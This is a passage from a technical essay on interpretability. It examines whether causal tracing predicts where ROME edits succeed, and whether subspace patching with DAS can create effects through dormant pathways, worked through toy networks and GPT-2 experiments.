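Several of the paper's further experiments rule out explanations that a defender of tracing might offer.

The researchers found no positive correlation at any layer when they repeated the analysis using the tracing effect at the last subject token only. They ran this check because ROME edits what the model does at that token, while the largest tracing effect at a layer may be at another token, and this mismatch could have hidden a correlation.

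Facts might also be spread across so many layers that an edit at any layer changes part of them. One test of this used only the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect. For these facts, the choice of edit layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 92.9%.

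The noise could also be at fault. Zhang and Nanda later found that adding noise to a subject can give quite a different map from swapping in another subject. Hase and colleagues did not try swapped subjects, but they tried a method without noise. They set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. These measurements also failed to predict where ROME would succeed, with correlations near zero across the layers.

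Widening the window to ten layers left the results almost unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, where the researchers edited 14 layers and tested only Error Injection and Fact Forcing, tracing added at most about 2 points. With the ROME team's original measures, which are not rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006. The correlation of −0.13 therefore seems to depend on how the two quantities are measured, and it doesn't justify concluding that facts resist editing in the layers where they are stored.

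### How much was there for tracing to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there are few failures for tracing to predict. Because of this ceiling effect, an easy edit and one that barely worked may both score 99%, and the data would not show the difference between them.

The ceiling also changes what the R² of 0.947 means. The paper reports that the root mean squared error, a measure of how far the predictions typically miss, was 0.073 for the layer-only regression and 0.315 for the tracing-only one. Combined with the R² values, either figure implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is a lot of spread for scores that are nearly all above 0.96, and it must come from layer 28. If one layer in nine differs from the others by an amount d, the variance between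 layers is

(1/9)(8/9)d².

Setting this equal to 0.947 × 0.32² gives a d of about 0.98. ROME's average score at layer 28 must therefore have been close to zero, and nearly all of the 0.947 comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

ROME could hardly have succeeded at the last layer. It writes the new answer at the last token of the subject, and later attention heads must carry it to the last token of the prompt. No attention heads follow the last MLP layer. The edited weights can still affect the prompt's last token directly, but ROME designs the edit for the subject's token. Hase and colleagues are right that the choice of layer predicts success far better than tracing does, but for ROME's rewrite scores this is mostly because the last layer does so poorly. The averages at the other eight layers differ by less than four points.

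This strengthens the practical case against using tracing to choose a layer, but weakens the evidence that tracing effects have nothing to do with how easy a fact is to edit. Always editing layer 6 gives an average rewrite score of 99%, so even a perfect method of choosing a layer for each fact could raise the average by only one point, and tracing can't help much with that choice. But because the edits nearly always work, the scores vary too little to test well whether tracing effects are related to ease of editing.

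The appendix has some. The *paraphrase score* is the same fraction as the rewrite score, but for reworded versions of the prompt. The *neighbourhood score* measures whether the edit left similar subjects alone, such as the Catalan county of Ripollès after the university's move to Sweden. If q and q′ are the probabilities of the false answer for the similar subject before and after the edit, then

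neighbourhood score = 1 − |q′ − q| / (0.5 + |q − 0.5|).

The denominator is the largest change possible from the starting value. If the probability of "Sweden" starts at 0.1 for Ripollès, it can move by at most 0.9, so a rise to 0.28 gives a score of 1 − 0.18/0.9 = 0.8.

The last column of the next table divides the extra variance that tracing explains by the variance that the layer leaves unexplained. This is a fairer measure than the raw gain because it doesn't penalize tracing for variance that the layer already explains. All rows are for Error Injection.

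| Method and score | Layer alone (%) | Layer and tracing (%) | Share of the remainder explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 94.7 | 94.8 | about 2 |
| ROME, paraphrase | 27.9 | 30.3 | 3.3 |
| ROME, neighbourhood | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Finetuning one layer, rewrite | 75.6 | 75.8 | 0.8 |
| Finetuning one layer, paraphrase | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Finetuning one layer, neighbourhood | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

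The paraphrase scores are the most useful here because the layer leaves most of their variance unexplained, 72% for ROME and 94% for finetuning. Tracing explained very little of that remainder. The 3.3% it explained for ROME may not count in its favour, because R² rises whether a relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores into one overall score, its relationship with the tracing effect was somewhat negative at most layers.

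A second dataset, ZSRE, uses questions instead of sentences to complete and has a lower ceiling. Its rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.16 around the average for their layer, compared with 0.07 on CounterFact, and the correlations were again near zero. The paraphrase, finetuning and ZSRE results together show that the ceiling does not explain the main finding, at least for edits that insert a new fact.

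Fact Forcing looks different by this measure. With finetuning, tracing explained about 9% of the variance that the choice of layer left unexplained, whether one layer was edited or five. If the relationship were equally strong at every layer, that would mean a correlation of about 0.3. This is modest, but larger than "at most 3.2 points of variance" suggests, and the paper describes a noticeable positive relationship at many layers. So tracing is related to how well one can edit a model given a corrupted name, though possibly only because tracing and Fact Forcing are nearly the same task.

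The paper's significance tests don't help much in judging these sizes. Most of the regressions cover more than 5,000 edits, enough for a gain of 0.1 points to reach p < 0.0001, as it does for ROME in the main experiment.

The regressions compare different facts at the same layer, whereas an editor wants to know which layer is best for a given fact. Some facts are probably harder to edit than others at any layer, and these differences add noise that could hide part of a real relationship. A more direct test would edit each fact at the layer where its own trace peaks and compare the result with an edit at a fixed layer. This test would be informative only if the editing method were weak enough to fail often. Hase and colleagues tuned their methods on 100 facts to score no higher than 99% at layer 6, which still left ROME at the ceiling.

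Such a test might not find much for ROME in GPT-J. On 2,000 CounterFact records, Meng and colleagues found that edits at a single fixed layer made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of the paraphrases. A better choice of layer could help most with the neighbourhood scores, which measure the effect on similar subjects. For these, the correct answer stayed more probable than the new one in only 78.9% of cases. However, tracing also explained the neighbourhood scores least.

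Editing early layers, however, generally caused more of what the ROME paper calls essence drift. For example, after an edit that moves an island, a model may start describing the island as a university campus. Hase and colleagues measured this by having the unedited model write short texts beginning with the subject's name and "is a", then checking how much worse the edited model was at predicting those texts. When they included this measure in the overall score, the differences between layers shrank and the best scores moved slightly towards the middle of the model, so the best layer to edit depends on which side effects one wants to avoid.

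### Have the ROME authors replied?

Meng and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Hase and colleagues acknowledge discussing their conclusions with Meng and Bau, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whether the two agreed. The latest version of the ROME paper dates from January 2023, the same month as the critique. Its main text does not mention the critique and still presents the match between edits and traces as confirmation that the facts are stored in the traced layers.

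Bau returned to the subject in 2024 with Arnab Sen Sharma, who had worked on MEMIT, and David Atkinson. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* cites Hase and colleagues' finding that the places tracing identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit. It treats this finding as established and gives it as a reason to try ROME on several parts of the Mamba model. In tests on 2,000 CounterFact records, edits to any of three matrices scored well across a range of early and middle layers. The paper says this matches what Hase and colleagues saw in transformers.

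The same paper also reports that performance does depend on which layer is edited. For two of the matrices, edits generalized worse after about layer 43. This fits the paper's tracing results, in which restoring the state at the last subject token has almost no effect after layer 46. By then the model has presumably moved the information to the end of the prompt. Edits to the third matrix generalized poorly in early layers, where it also had a smaller role in the tracing results.

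Tracing was a less reliable guide to which matrix to edit. One matrix controls a gate whose tracing effects were mostly at the last subject token, like those of a transformer's MLP layers, so it seemed a natural choice. ROME could insert facts there, but its success dropped suddenly at some middle layers. Editing the matrix that produces each block's final output worked best. The researchers point out that this output also had stronger tracing effects at the subject than the gate did, but the two tracing patterns had suggested different matrices, and the researchers had to try the edits to find out which was better.

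This is at most a partial defence of tracing. These comparisons are all between averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues never denied that such averages can agree. The Mamba study didn't test whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where to edit it.

The ROME paper conjectures that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, which could explain some of the critique's results. If this is right, ROME should work throughout the middle layers even when a fact's trace peaks at only one of them, as it did. But the conjecture doesn't explain the high rewrite scores at layers 1 and 25. It also makes tracing less useful for editing, since an editor who knows the right range of layers would gain nothing more from tracing a particular fact.

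Meng and colleagues based the conjecture partly on a study of BERT, an older language model. They cite it as showing that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite it as showing that arbitrary reordering does great damage. Explaining the disagreement on AXRP, Hase said from memory that swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by about 2 or 3 points, while swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30. Some readers are impressed by how small the first loss is, but Hase thinks three points is substantial. The conjecture is only about middle layers, so the smaller loss is more relevant, and it is consistent with either view.

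### What Hase and colleagues concede

Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing has informed editing in the choice of token. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits what the model does at that token. In a footnote, they add that the evidence for this is also an average, and that a fact-by-fact analysis like their own would be more convincing. They give tracing less credit for the choice of MLP layers over attention layers. Both can have large tracing effects, and it was editing experiments that showed MLP weights to be the better target.

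They argue that the mismatch arises because finding where the model's activations carry information about a fact is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. A trace can therefore be accurate without helping to choose which layer to edit. They suggest that edits to other layers may succeed by overriding what the traced layers contribute.

This concession weakens the ROME team's argument. The ROME paper had used successful edits as evidence that the trace was right, but they no longer count as evidence if tracing and editing answer different questions. Hase and colleagues ask whether such experiments add any evidence at all, in the ROME paper or in the eleven other studies they list.

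They also caution that their results may not extend to larger models, other kinds of knowledge, or other methods of localization or editing. They tested two models, the larger with six billion parameters, on two datasets of short English prompts about simple relations. They think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

Hase went further in the 2024 interview, when AXRP host Daniel Filan asked whether the result might simply mean that a fact has no single location in the model. Hase called the idea that information is localized "potentially naive" and said they had "probably disproved" it. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong. If an edit can override what other layers contribute, as the paper suggests, it could succeed at layer 5 even if the original fact were stored entirely at layer 15.

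## How can patching a subspace work through a pathway the model does not use?

Hase and colleagues questioned claims about whole layers, but the second dispute is about subspace patching, which swaps only an activation's projections onto chosen directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can produce the output a researcher hopes for by creating a signal that is absent from the model's ordinary runs. Readers can check the linear algebra at the core of their argument by hand.

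### From components to directions

Patching a whole component replaces all the information it carries, and choosing prompts carefully can only partly separate the different kinds. Patching individual hidden units is more selective, but Wu and colleagues object that it assumes each unit has a distinct causal role. If a concept is spread over many units that are also used for other concepts, no choice of units will isolate it.

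*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and it answers yes only if both are 1. The hidden units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose we think h₁ represents the first input. To test this, we run the network on (0, 1), which normally gives no, and replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If h₁ represented the first input, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is still no.

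The hidden vector still encodes the first input, because its projection on the direction (0.94, 0.34) always equals x₁. Swapping only that projection changes the hidden vector to (0.60, 1.28), the same vector the network computes for the input (1, 1), and the answer becomes yes.

### How DAS learns a subspace

In a layer with thousands of units, nobody can find such directions by inspection, so DAS learns them. The researcher begins with a hypothesis in the form of a small causal model with named intermediate variables. One task in the original paper gives a network four objects and asks whether the two pairs are alike, in that both are equal or both unequal. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, and (A, B, C, C) as false. The hypothesis is that the network computes two variables, Left (are the first two objects equal?) and Right (are the last two equal?), and then compares them. To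 find a subspace for Left, DAS works as follows:

1. Take a base input, say (A, B, C, C), and a source input, say (D, D, E, F). Left is false for the base and true for the source.
2. Use the causal model to work out the answer for the base if Left alone took its value from the source. Left and Right would both be true, so the label is "true". The correct answer to each input by itself is "false", so the network can't produce the label by simply repeating its answer to the source.
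3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both hidden vectors by a rotation matrix Q. Copy the first k coordinates of the rotated source vector into the rotated base vector, rotate the result back, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Compute the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the network now gives to the label. Adjust Q by gradient descent to lower the average loss over many pairs, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

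The first k rows of Q are then the learned directions for Left. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of patches after which the network's answer matches the label. On the equality task, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 on its training data, while alignments with groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.73.

The same procedure can compare hypotheses. In *Interpretability at Scale*, the Alpaca model's task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds. Two hypotheses in which Alpaca checks the price against a bound matched or exceeded the model's own 85% accuracy on the task. Two others, based on the midpoint of the range or on the range as a whole, peaked at about 72%. The search space is large, though, because the rotation matrix for Alpaca is 4,096 by 4,096, with nearly 17 million entries.

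The DAS loss depends only on the output after the patch, so a successful patch can leave open what the subspace represents. Two results in the original DAS paper suggest this. In a language task, a subspace appeared to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an interchange accuracy of 1.00. A second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that each represented the identity of one word. A control experiment applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The paper treats this as a reassuring check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but the result also shows that DAS can partly succeed in a network that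 has not learned the task when there are enough hidden units to search through.

### Patching along one direction

Makelov and colleagues concentrate on a single direction. Let b be the activation in the base run, s the activation at the same place in the source run, and v a vector of length 1. The patch replaces b with

b′ = b + (v·s − v·b)v.

The term in brackets is a single number, the difference between the two projections on v. The patch changes the base run's projection on v to the source run's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In the 20-degree network, the difference is 1, and b′ happens to equal s. For several directions, which form the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes b′ = b + VVᵀ(s − b).

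A one-direction patch thus adds a multiple of v to the activation. The two inputs determine the size of the multiple, and the later layers determine its effect on the output. The patch works only if the two inputs have different projections on v and adding v can change the output. In the 20-degree network, v meets both conditions because it carries the first input and the answer depends on that input. But v can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions, one for each condition.

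Let d be a direction whose projection differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. Let e be a direction that could move the output but whose projection is the same for both inputs. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Now patch along their sum,

v = (d + e)/√2.

Since e·s = e·b, only d contributes to the difference in projections. Writing δ for d·s − d·b, we get v·s − v·b = δ/√2, and therefore

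b′ = b + (δ/2)d + (δ/2)e.

If the activation consists of the hidden units of an MLP layer, and d is in the null space of the down-projection W_out, the layer's output becomes

W_out b′ = W_out b + (δ/2)W_out e.

Patching along d alone adds a vector that W_out sends to zero, and patching along e alone adds nothing. Patching along their sum uses the variation along d to push the activation along e.

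In the earlier toy MLP layer, with W_out = (3, 4), the projection on the null-space direction n = (0.8, −0.6) was 5 for the Eiffel Tower and −5 for the Colosseum. If the projection on the row-space direction r = (0.6, 0.8) is 10 for both, the output is 50 for both, so patching the whole layer doesn't change the output. But patching the Eiffel Tower's value along (n + r)/√2 into the Colosseum's activation raises the projections on n and r by 5 each, which raises the output from 50 to 75.

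The two directions need not contribute equally. If v makes an angle α with d, the patch moves the activation along e by δ cos α sin α. Makelov and colleagues prove that this movement is largest at 45 degrees, provided that the projection on e is constant. It falls off slowly on either side. The first hidden unit of the toy layer, (1, 0), is at about 37 degrees to n, and patching that unit alone raises the output to 74. Patching only the second unit lowers it to 26. When both units are patched, the two changes cancel, so the layer as a whole appears to do nothing. Makelov and colleagues mention an equivalent description of the effect, in which a component contains two subspaces with opposite influences and the patch changes only one of them.

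Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out how large the effect can get. Let Δ be s − b and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and the largest change that any single direction can produce for one pair of inputs is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|).

In the toy layer, w·Δ is 0, |w| is 5 and |Δ| is 10, so the maximum is 25, which is the increase from 50 to 75. So even when patching the whole activation has no effect, patching some direction within it does, as long as the output responds to the activation and the two activations differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked their first-order results with the proof checker Lean.

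### Disconnected and dormant, defined

Makelov and colleagues define the two kinds of direction for subspaces of any dimension. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let U be a subspace of a component's activations. Let u(y) be the projection of the component's activation onto U when the model runs on input y, and let M(x; U ← u) be the output on x when a researcher sets that projection to u.

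- U is *causally disconnected* if M(x; U ← u) = M(x) for every value u.
- U is *dormant* if M(x; U ← u(y)) ≈ M(x) with high probability when x and y come from the inputs under study, but some other value u changes the output substantially.

The null space of W_out is disconnected for every prompt, but whether a direction is dormant depends on the inputs. A direction that hardly varies across sentences about landmarks may vary a lot in other text. "A pathway the model does not use" therefore means one it does not use on the inputs being studied. The definition also doesn't specify how close "≈" must be or how large a change counts as substantial, so calling a direction in a real model dormant takes some judgement.

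Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that moving an activation along a dormant direction takes it outside the range of values the model produces by itself. This alone does not discredit a patch, because ordinary patches often do the same. For example, if a model's natural activations fill a disc, combining one coordinate from one point with the other coordinate from another can give a point outside the disc. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, such as those in the null space of the next matrix, from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. The patch along (d + e)/√2 makes a harmless change along d and a potentially pernicious one along e.

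### A network with three hidden units

So far the patched layer has had no role in the task. Makelov and colleagues add a working pathway next to it, in a linear network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden values are therefore (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

Unit 1 copies the input but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 has the largest output weight but is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. Unit 3 carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1.

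| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the projections of (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) on the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying the direction by the difference, 4/√2, gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

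Unit 3 keeps its old value and contributes 1 to the output. The other 4 comes from unit 2, which is never active in an ordinary run. With a source input x′ and a base input x, the patched hidden values are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is always x′. The outputs alone do not distinguish this patch from a patch of unit 3, so DAS, which trains on outputs, would rate the two equally. The output matches x′ exactly only because unit 2 has an output weight of 2, which makes up for the patch moving that unit by half the difference between the inputs. With a weight of 1, the output would be 3, and a researcher might conclude that the patched subspace contributes partially to the computation.

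The row for units 1 and 2 shows that a larger subspace can have a smaller effect. It contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, but patching it copies each unit's own value from the source, and unit 2 is 0 there too. The effect can still occur in subspaces of many dimensions. One way to get it is to combine (1, 1, 0)/√2 with further directions along which the two runs agree, since these add nothing to the patch. (The paper's appendix instead combines such directions with the whole plane of the disconnected and dormant directions. By the calculation above, patching that subspace would have no effect.)

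In this example, the choice of axes determines which pathway counts as the real one. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden space can make (1, 1, 0)/√2 take over the role of unit 3, while one of the other two axes becomes a disconnected direction and the other a dormant one. They therefore call the distinction between the pathways artificial in this example, but argue that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues use the same network to argue that the test for spurious directions also rejects unit 3.

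### Why such directions should be common

In a transformer, units 1 and 2 correspond to directions among the hidden units of an MLP layer, and unit 3 corresponds to the residual stream that bypasses that layer. Suppose an attention head in an early layer writes a two-valued feature into the stream along a direction f, a head in a later layer reads it from there, and an MLP layer between them plays no part. Makelov and colleagues expect the hidden units of any such MLP layer to contain a direction that, when patched, changes the output as if the feature had changed, though perhaps more weakly. This requires a dormant direction that writes to f and a disconnected direction that varies with the feature.

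The dormant direction exists if W_out has full rank, meaning that its output can be any vector in the stream. Some combination of hidden units then produces f. The shortest is W_out⁺f, where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out, and it satisfies W_out W_out⁺f = f. The proof assumes full rank, which has to be checked by measurement. Makelov and colleagues computed the 100 smallest singular values of W_out, which indicate how strongly the matrix transmits its weakest directions, in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Nearly all were well above zero.

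W_out⁺f is also dormant if the MLP layer's output is the same for both values of the feature, because W_out⁺f lies in the row space of W_out, and an activation's projection onto any row-space direction depends only on the layer's output. In a real model the output will vary at least a little, so one has to measure how close to dormant the direction is in each case.

The null space of W_out has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2 small, which is enough room for a disconnected direction. But the activations must also vary with the feature inside that space, so information about the feature has to pass through W_in and the nonlinearity and then survive projection onto the null space. W_in has full rank and the accompanying rescaling is close to linear, so the feature should reach the nonlinearity intact, but the nonlinearity could destroy it.

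Makelov and colleagues supported this step with a measurement and a lemma. They ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and picked sets of four activations. For each set, they computed the dot product of two differences, one between the first two activations and one between the last two. They did this before the nonlinearity and again after both the nonlinearity and the projection onto the null space. If the second dot product is always the same multiple of the first, the transformation has preserved the relevant geometry. Over 250,000 sets per layer, the first dot product predicted the second with an r² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first. The lemma proves that if the relationship were exact, two groups of activations that a flat boundary separates before the transformation would remain separable afterwards. Because the relationship is only approximate, the lemma makes it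 plausible that the feature survives but does not prove it.

They also tested directly whether information in the stream reaches the hidden units. Linear regressions on the hidden units predicted the stream's projection on randomly chosen directions with an average R² of 0.71 on held-out data. They also added a random vector to the stream or subtracted it, then trained a classifier to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the vector was a tenth as long as the stream vector, and 83% when it was a thousandth as long. But both tests used all the hidden units, and the argument needs the information to be in the null space.

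The rest of the argument is conjecture. It assumes that the feature lies along one direction, that this direction stays the same through several layers, and that information often bypasses MLP layers that play no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues support the last assumption with earlier studies in which most components, including most MLP layers, contributed little to the task. Those studies cover only a few tasks, so the claim that such bypassing is common across everything a language model does remains a reasonable guess.

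Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument gives little information about the size of the effect. The patch adds (δ/2)W_out e to the stream, where δ is the difference between the two runs along the disconnected direction. A classifier can separate two groups that are very close together, but δ would then be small and the patch might barely change the output. Researchers therefore have to test trained models to see whether the effect is large enough to mislead them. Makelov and colleagues report a sizeable effect in GPT-2 small, and an even larger one after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. This is consistent with the argument, which hardly depends on what the layer has learned. Wu and colleagues doubt the strength of that evidence but agree that the arrangement will be common.

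## Was the effect shown in real language models?

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in two models. In GPT-2 small, patching one direction in an MLP layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the right answer, although patching the whole layer removed none of it. In GPT-2 XL, the same kind of patch changed which fact the model recalled. Wu and colleagues think this evidence is weak. They repeated part of the GPT-2 small experiment and got nearly the same numbers, so the two groups disagree mostly about how to interpret the results.

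### How GPT-2 small chooses the right name

The GPT-2 small experiment uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", the model should answer "Mary", the name mentioned only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this ability using 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. Researchers still use the task. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong, about a fifth of its sample.

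One part of this circuit keeps track of where the repeated name first appeared. John comes second in the opening clause above, but would come first in "After John and Mary sat down". Four *S-Inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8 detect the difference and write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. For the sentence above, the signal amounts to an instruction not to attend to the second name. *Name Mover heads* in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. (The layer numbers start from 0.)

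The signal has only two values, so a single direction could represent it. MLP layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, and Wang and colleagues found that the layer made no significant contribution. If Makelov and colleagues' general argument is right, the layer's hidden units should contain a direction that changes the answer when patched, even though the model does not use that direction.

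### Patching the layer and the stream

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the 3,072 hidden units of MLP layer 8 and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts, half with the same two names in both prompts and half with four different names. DAS adjusted each direction so that patching along it from the source prompt into the base prompt favoured the name that would be correct if the base prompt's repeated name were in the same position as the source prompt's.

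To test the directions, they patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. For example, the source might be "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to" and the base "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer to both is "Mary". In the source run, the signal steers the Name Mover heads away from the first name. If the patch transfers that signal to the base run, where Mary comes first, the heads should copy "John" instead, making the model give the wrong name.

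Their main measure of success is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). If D is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, then

FLDD = 1 − D(patched) / D(unpatched).

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it left the two names equally likely. Above 100%, the wrong name is more likely. A negative value means that the patch made the right name more likely relative to the wrong one.

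D is also the natural logarithm of the odds between the two names. Makelov and colleagues report an average D of about 3.5 without a patch. Since e^3.5 is about 33, the right name is typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. (Their appendix gives an average of 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1.) The last column of the table converts each average FLDD into odds for a prompt that starts at D = 3.5.

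| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy | Odds of right name to wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% | 44 to 1 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 6.5 to 1 |
| Row-space part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% | 21 to 1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% | 1 to 2.3 |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% | 1 to 4.2 |

Patching the learned MLP direction lowers D from 3.5 to about 1.9 and the odds in favor of the right name from 33:1 to 6.5:1. If the two names were the only candidates, the probability of the right one would fall from 97% to 87%. This drop is substantial, but the model still nearly always gives the right name the higher probability, so the interchange accuracy is only 4.2%.

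Patching the whole layer has no such effect, and even makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer.

Removing the null-space part of the direction reduced the FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5%, even though patching that part alone necessarily gave an FLDD of 0%. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that would produce the largest effect.

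These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from the null space. Write the direction as v = 0.65n + 0.75r, where n and r have length 1 and lie in the null space and row space. Let δₙ and δᵣ be the differences between the two runs along n and r. Patching r alone moves the activation along r by δᵣ, while patching v moves it along r by

0.75 × (0.65δₙ + 0.75δᵣ).

If the FLDD is proportional to the movement along r, the δᵣ term contributes 0.75² × 13.5, or about 8 of the 46.7 points, since δᵣ alone gives 13.5 points. The other 39 come from δₙ, which must then be about six times as large as δᵣ. The row-space part is therefore only approximately dormant, but most of the patch's effect depends on variation that the model's later layers never receive in an ordinary run.

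Makelov and colleagues also plotted how far the activations extend along each part. Prompts with the two name orders separated more clearly along the null-space part than the row-space part. Wu and colleagues object that such plots cannot support strong causal claims. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons in GPT-2 XL can correlate strongly with a concept yet have little or no effect on the model's predictions when it uses that concept.

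The objection is valid for the plots, but the main evidence is the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%, which comes from comparing two interventions. Huang and colleagues' finding also fits the proposed mechanism, since a disconnected direction correlates with the concept but has no effect.

### Is the shift large enough to matter?

Wu and colleagues interpret an interchange accuracy of 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". They compare it with GPT-2 small's 91.6% accuracy on IOI prompts and with the accuracies of around 85% they had obtained with DAS in Alpaca. If DAS found nothing in the MLP layer, there is no misleading result to explain.

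The 91.6% figure is too high a standard for a patch after layer 8, because even replacing the entire residual stream at the last token made the model give the wrong name only 54.8% of the time. But 4.2% is also far below 54.8%.

They also object to FLDD because it can approach 100% without any change in the model's answers. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, and a patch lowers this to 0.5025. If there are only two candidate names, D falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the FLDD is 50%, even though the model was almost undecided both before and after the patch.

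The arithmetic is right, but the example is far from the typical IOI prompt, which starts at odds of 33 to 1. Halving D from there clearly lowers the model's confidence. A stronger, related objection is that the reported FLDD is an average of ratios, so a few prompts with D close to zero could strongly influence it. Makelov and colleagues describe the effect as consistent, but a median would have settled whether a few such prompts were driving the average.

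An average can also be misleading about how many answers change. One of Makelov and colleagues' directions has an FLDD of 111.5% but an interchange accuracy of 45.1%, although they say that an FLDD above 100% indicates that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not.

The two scores are closely related. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, interchange accuracy applies a threshold to the same log odds when it counts which of two answers the model prefers. (Makelov and colleagues define it in two ways. In the full version of their paper, the model has to predict the wrong name. In the version that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024, the patch only has to reverse the order of the two names, even if the model prefers some third word. Both versions report the same percentages.)

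Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because a threshold can hide the contribution of a single component. Four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so patching one of the three would probably not change the answer, even though all three contribute. They argue that a component is significant if patching it consistently removes about half of the preference, because patching three such components together would change the prediction. If the effects added up, three patches of 46.7% would bring D from 3.5 down to −1.4. A patch of the residual stream is not limited to one component.

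Wu and colleagues' own results support this argument. They trained a separate DAS direction on each attention head in layer 8, and every head had an interchange accuracy of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. By the standard Wu and colleagues apply to the MLP layer, DAS would have found no relevant structure in those heads either. A low interchange accuracy for one component therefore doesn't show that a patch there is unimportant.

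The objection still limits what the IOI experiment shows about DAS in practice. A researcher who judged the MLP direction by interchange accuracy, as the developers of DAS recommend, would have rejected it. The direction could mislead someone who looks for large logit shifts and does not compare them with the shifts from patching the whole layer.

### Checks on the MLP result

DAS has thousands of adjustable numbers, so the direction it finds might depend on accidental features of the training prompts. Makelov and colleagues drew on 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and held out half of each for testing. They used three sentence templates, two for training and one for testing. The results in the table come from the held-out names, objects, places and template. The direction is therefore not specific to particular names or to one wording, although all three templates are short, begin with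 "Then" and put the names in the same two positions.

To test what happens when DAS overfits, they also trained it on prompts with only two names and a single template. They expected it to find working directions in every layer by exploiting noise in the few activations available. The scores were much higher on the training prompts than on the full test set. But even on the training prompts, the effect was large only around layer 8, where the position signal is available and still useful. In other layers it was sometimes above zero, but never large. The introduction to the conference version nevertheless says the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

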